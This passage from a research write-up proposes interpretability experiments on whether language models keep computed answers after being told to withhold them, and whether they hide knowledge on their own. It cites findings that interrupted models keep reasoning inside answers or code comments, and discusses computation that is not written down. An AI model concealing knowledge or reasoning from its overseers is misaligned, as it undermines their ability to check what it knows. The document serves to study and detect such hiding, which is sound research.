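In the token test, the cue arrives while the model is generating text. In the closest existing work, *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models that write out their reasoning before answering. They cut the reasoning off at points from 10% to 90% of its normal length. In one condition, they inserted the token that ends the reasoning, so the model had to begin its answer.

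The models often kept reasoning inside the answer. On hard problems, interrupting them early made some answers up to ten times as long as usual, and models asked for code sometimes reasoned in the code comments. When Wu and colleagues instead asked for a faster answer, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. The experiments recorded only the text, so they can't show what remained in the internal states of a model that did stop.

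Telling a model from the start not to reason has mixed results too. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five models with their reasoning modes switched off. On open-ended questions, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only replies from almost zero to about 40%, but average accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Some of the missing reasoning must therefore have helped accuracy, and the models did not fully replace it with hidden computation. Lei and colleagues make no claim about how much hidden computation took place.

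An analysis of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, examined its internals to find what makes it end its reasoning. The model could often give the right answer long before it stopped. The researcher took the sentence in which the model eventually stated its answer and inserted it at an earlier point where the model could already answer correctly. The model then ended its reasoning in 94% of cases, compared with 8% when the sentence contained a different number. Ablating four late MLPs left the model unable to stop, although its text remained coherent.

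These MLPs seem to check whether the written answer matches one the model has already computed. They help end the reasoning by raising the score of the stop token, and the model then gives its answer. There is no sign that they suppress the answer.

A token test for withholding would insert "You must not name it" a chosen number of tokens before the answer. The cue is available to every later forward pass, so even a cue just before the answer has a full pass in which to take effect. If the model still gives the answer, a shortage of layers can't be the reason. When a name takes several tokens, the test can also measure partial responses. Writing the first part of a name and then breaking off shows that a response was under way, as does a muscle contraction without a key press in a human stop-signal test.

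Researchers could find out when a reasoning model's answer first becomes available by ending its reasoning at different points and asking for the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does something similar with a probe, which predicts from a partly finished chain of reasoning whether the model's current answer will be its final one. Researchers could then give the cue shortly before or after the answer becomes available.

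If the stop cue comes after the model has worked out the answer, a probe should still be able to read the answer once the model has stopped. If the cue comes before that point and the answer becomes readable later anyway, the model must have kept working on the problem without writing about it. Both points hold only if the model has not yet written the answer down, since a probe could otherwise pick it up from the text.

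### Controls

"You must now name it" can serve in both tests as a control that is as noticeable as the "not" instruction. In the depth test, researchers would also copy states from a second, slightly reworded "now" prompt. If this stopped the answer as often as copying the "not" states did, the cause would be the mixing of two runs rather than the meaning of the instruction.

On each trial, researchers should check that stopping started by measuring whether the components that normally lower the answer's score became active. Otherwise, they could mistake a stop that was never triggered for one that was late or weak. Even an active signal does not guarantee a stop. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a model that moves step by step towards a goal and has an internal direction for giving up. Adding this direction reliably made the model stop, while adding random directions of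 the same size did not. But the giving-up signal could be active while the model went on to make an illegal move.

To check whether an answer is still present after a model successfully withholds it, researchers would train a probe on ordinary runs and on other facts, then test whether it ranks the withheld answer above matched wrong ones. A probe that finds nothing may not work on the new states, so it should also be tested on a case where the answer is certainly present. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the word game Taboo, suggests such a case, because it blocked words during generation as well as forbidding them in the prompt. Blocking a token only at the output leaves the forward pass unchanged, so a working probe should still find the answer.

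**Selective recovery.** Ablating the suppressing components, including any in the last layer, should raise "Paris" more than it raises "Lyon" (another French city) or "Rome" (another capital).

Researchers could teach invented facts to one copy of a model but not to another, then run the whole procedure on both. If the procedure "recovers" the facts from the second copy, which never learned them, the procedure itself is producing the answers.

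### From instructed withholding to hidden answers

A successful depth test would show how a model withholds facts when someone tells it to, which is not yet evidence that it hides anything on its own. The next step would be to take the late components that the test identified and ablate them on questions that the model gets wrong without any instruction to withhold. The main explanations for such errors predict different results:

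| Explanation | Before the late components act | When researchers ablate them | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge | The right answer leads matched wrong ones | The right answer gains more than matched wrong ones | No such gain in a model that never knew the fact |
| Calibration | The leading answer has a higher probability than at the output, whether it is right or wrong | The leading answer gains probability, but the order hardly changes | The model becomes overconfident |
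| Default answer | The usual reply has not yet overtaken the others | The usual reply loses to all the others about equally | Subtracting each reply's average logit raises accuracy |
| Readout error | A probe favours the right answer, but its logit does not | The right answer gains no advantage | Asking for the answer in another form may recover it |

A readout error here means that the components that produce the reply do not use information that the model has. Hou and colleagues found a likely example when they asked models to rate their confidence in their answers and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models gave to the two answer options. In 41 models with enough data, the probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time, on average, while the stated confidence did so only 57% of the time. The models had useful information about their own accuracy that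 their ratings mostly did not express, but nothing suggests that a component was suppressing it.

The researchers also found what looks like a default answer. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7% of strings correctly in a test of artificial grammar but bet the lower amount every time. When they labelled the two amounts A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models still chose the same letter on at least 90% of bets. Someone who saw only the bets might have concluded that these models had low confidence in their answers, but most were probably choosing the same letter regardless of the amount.

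The fading "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would be a good first case for the ablation. Researchers know on every trial whether they injected a concept, so they know the right answer. The drop also happens within two or three layers of the output, so there are few components to search and few later layers where self-repair could occur.
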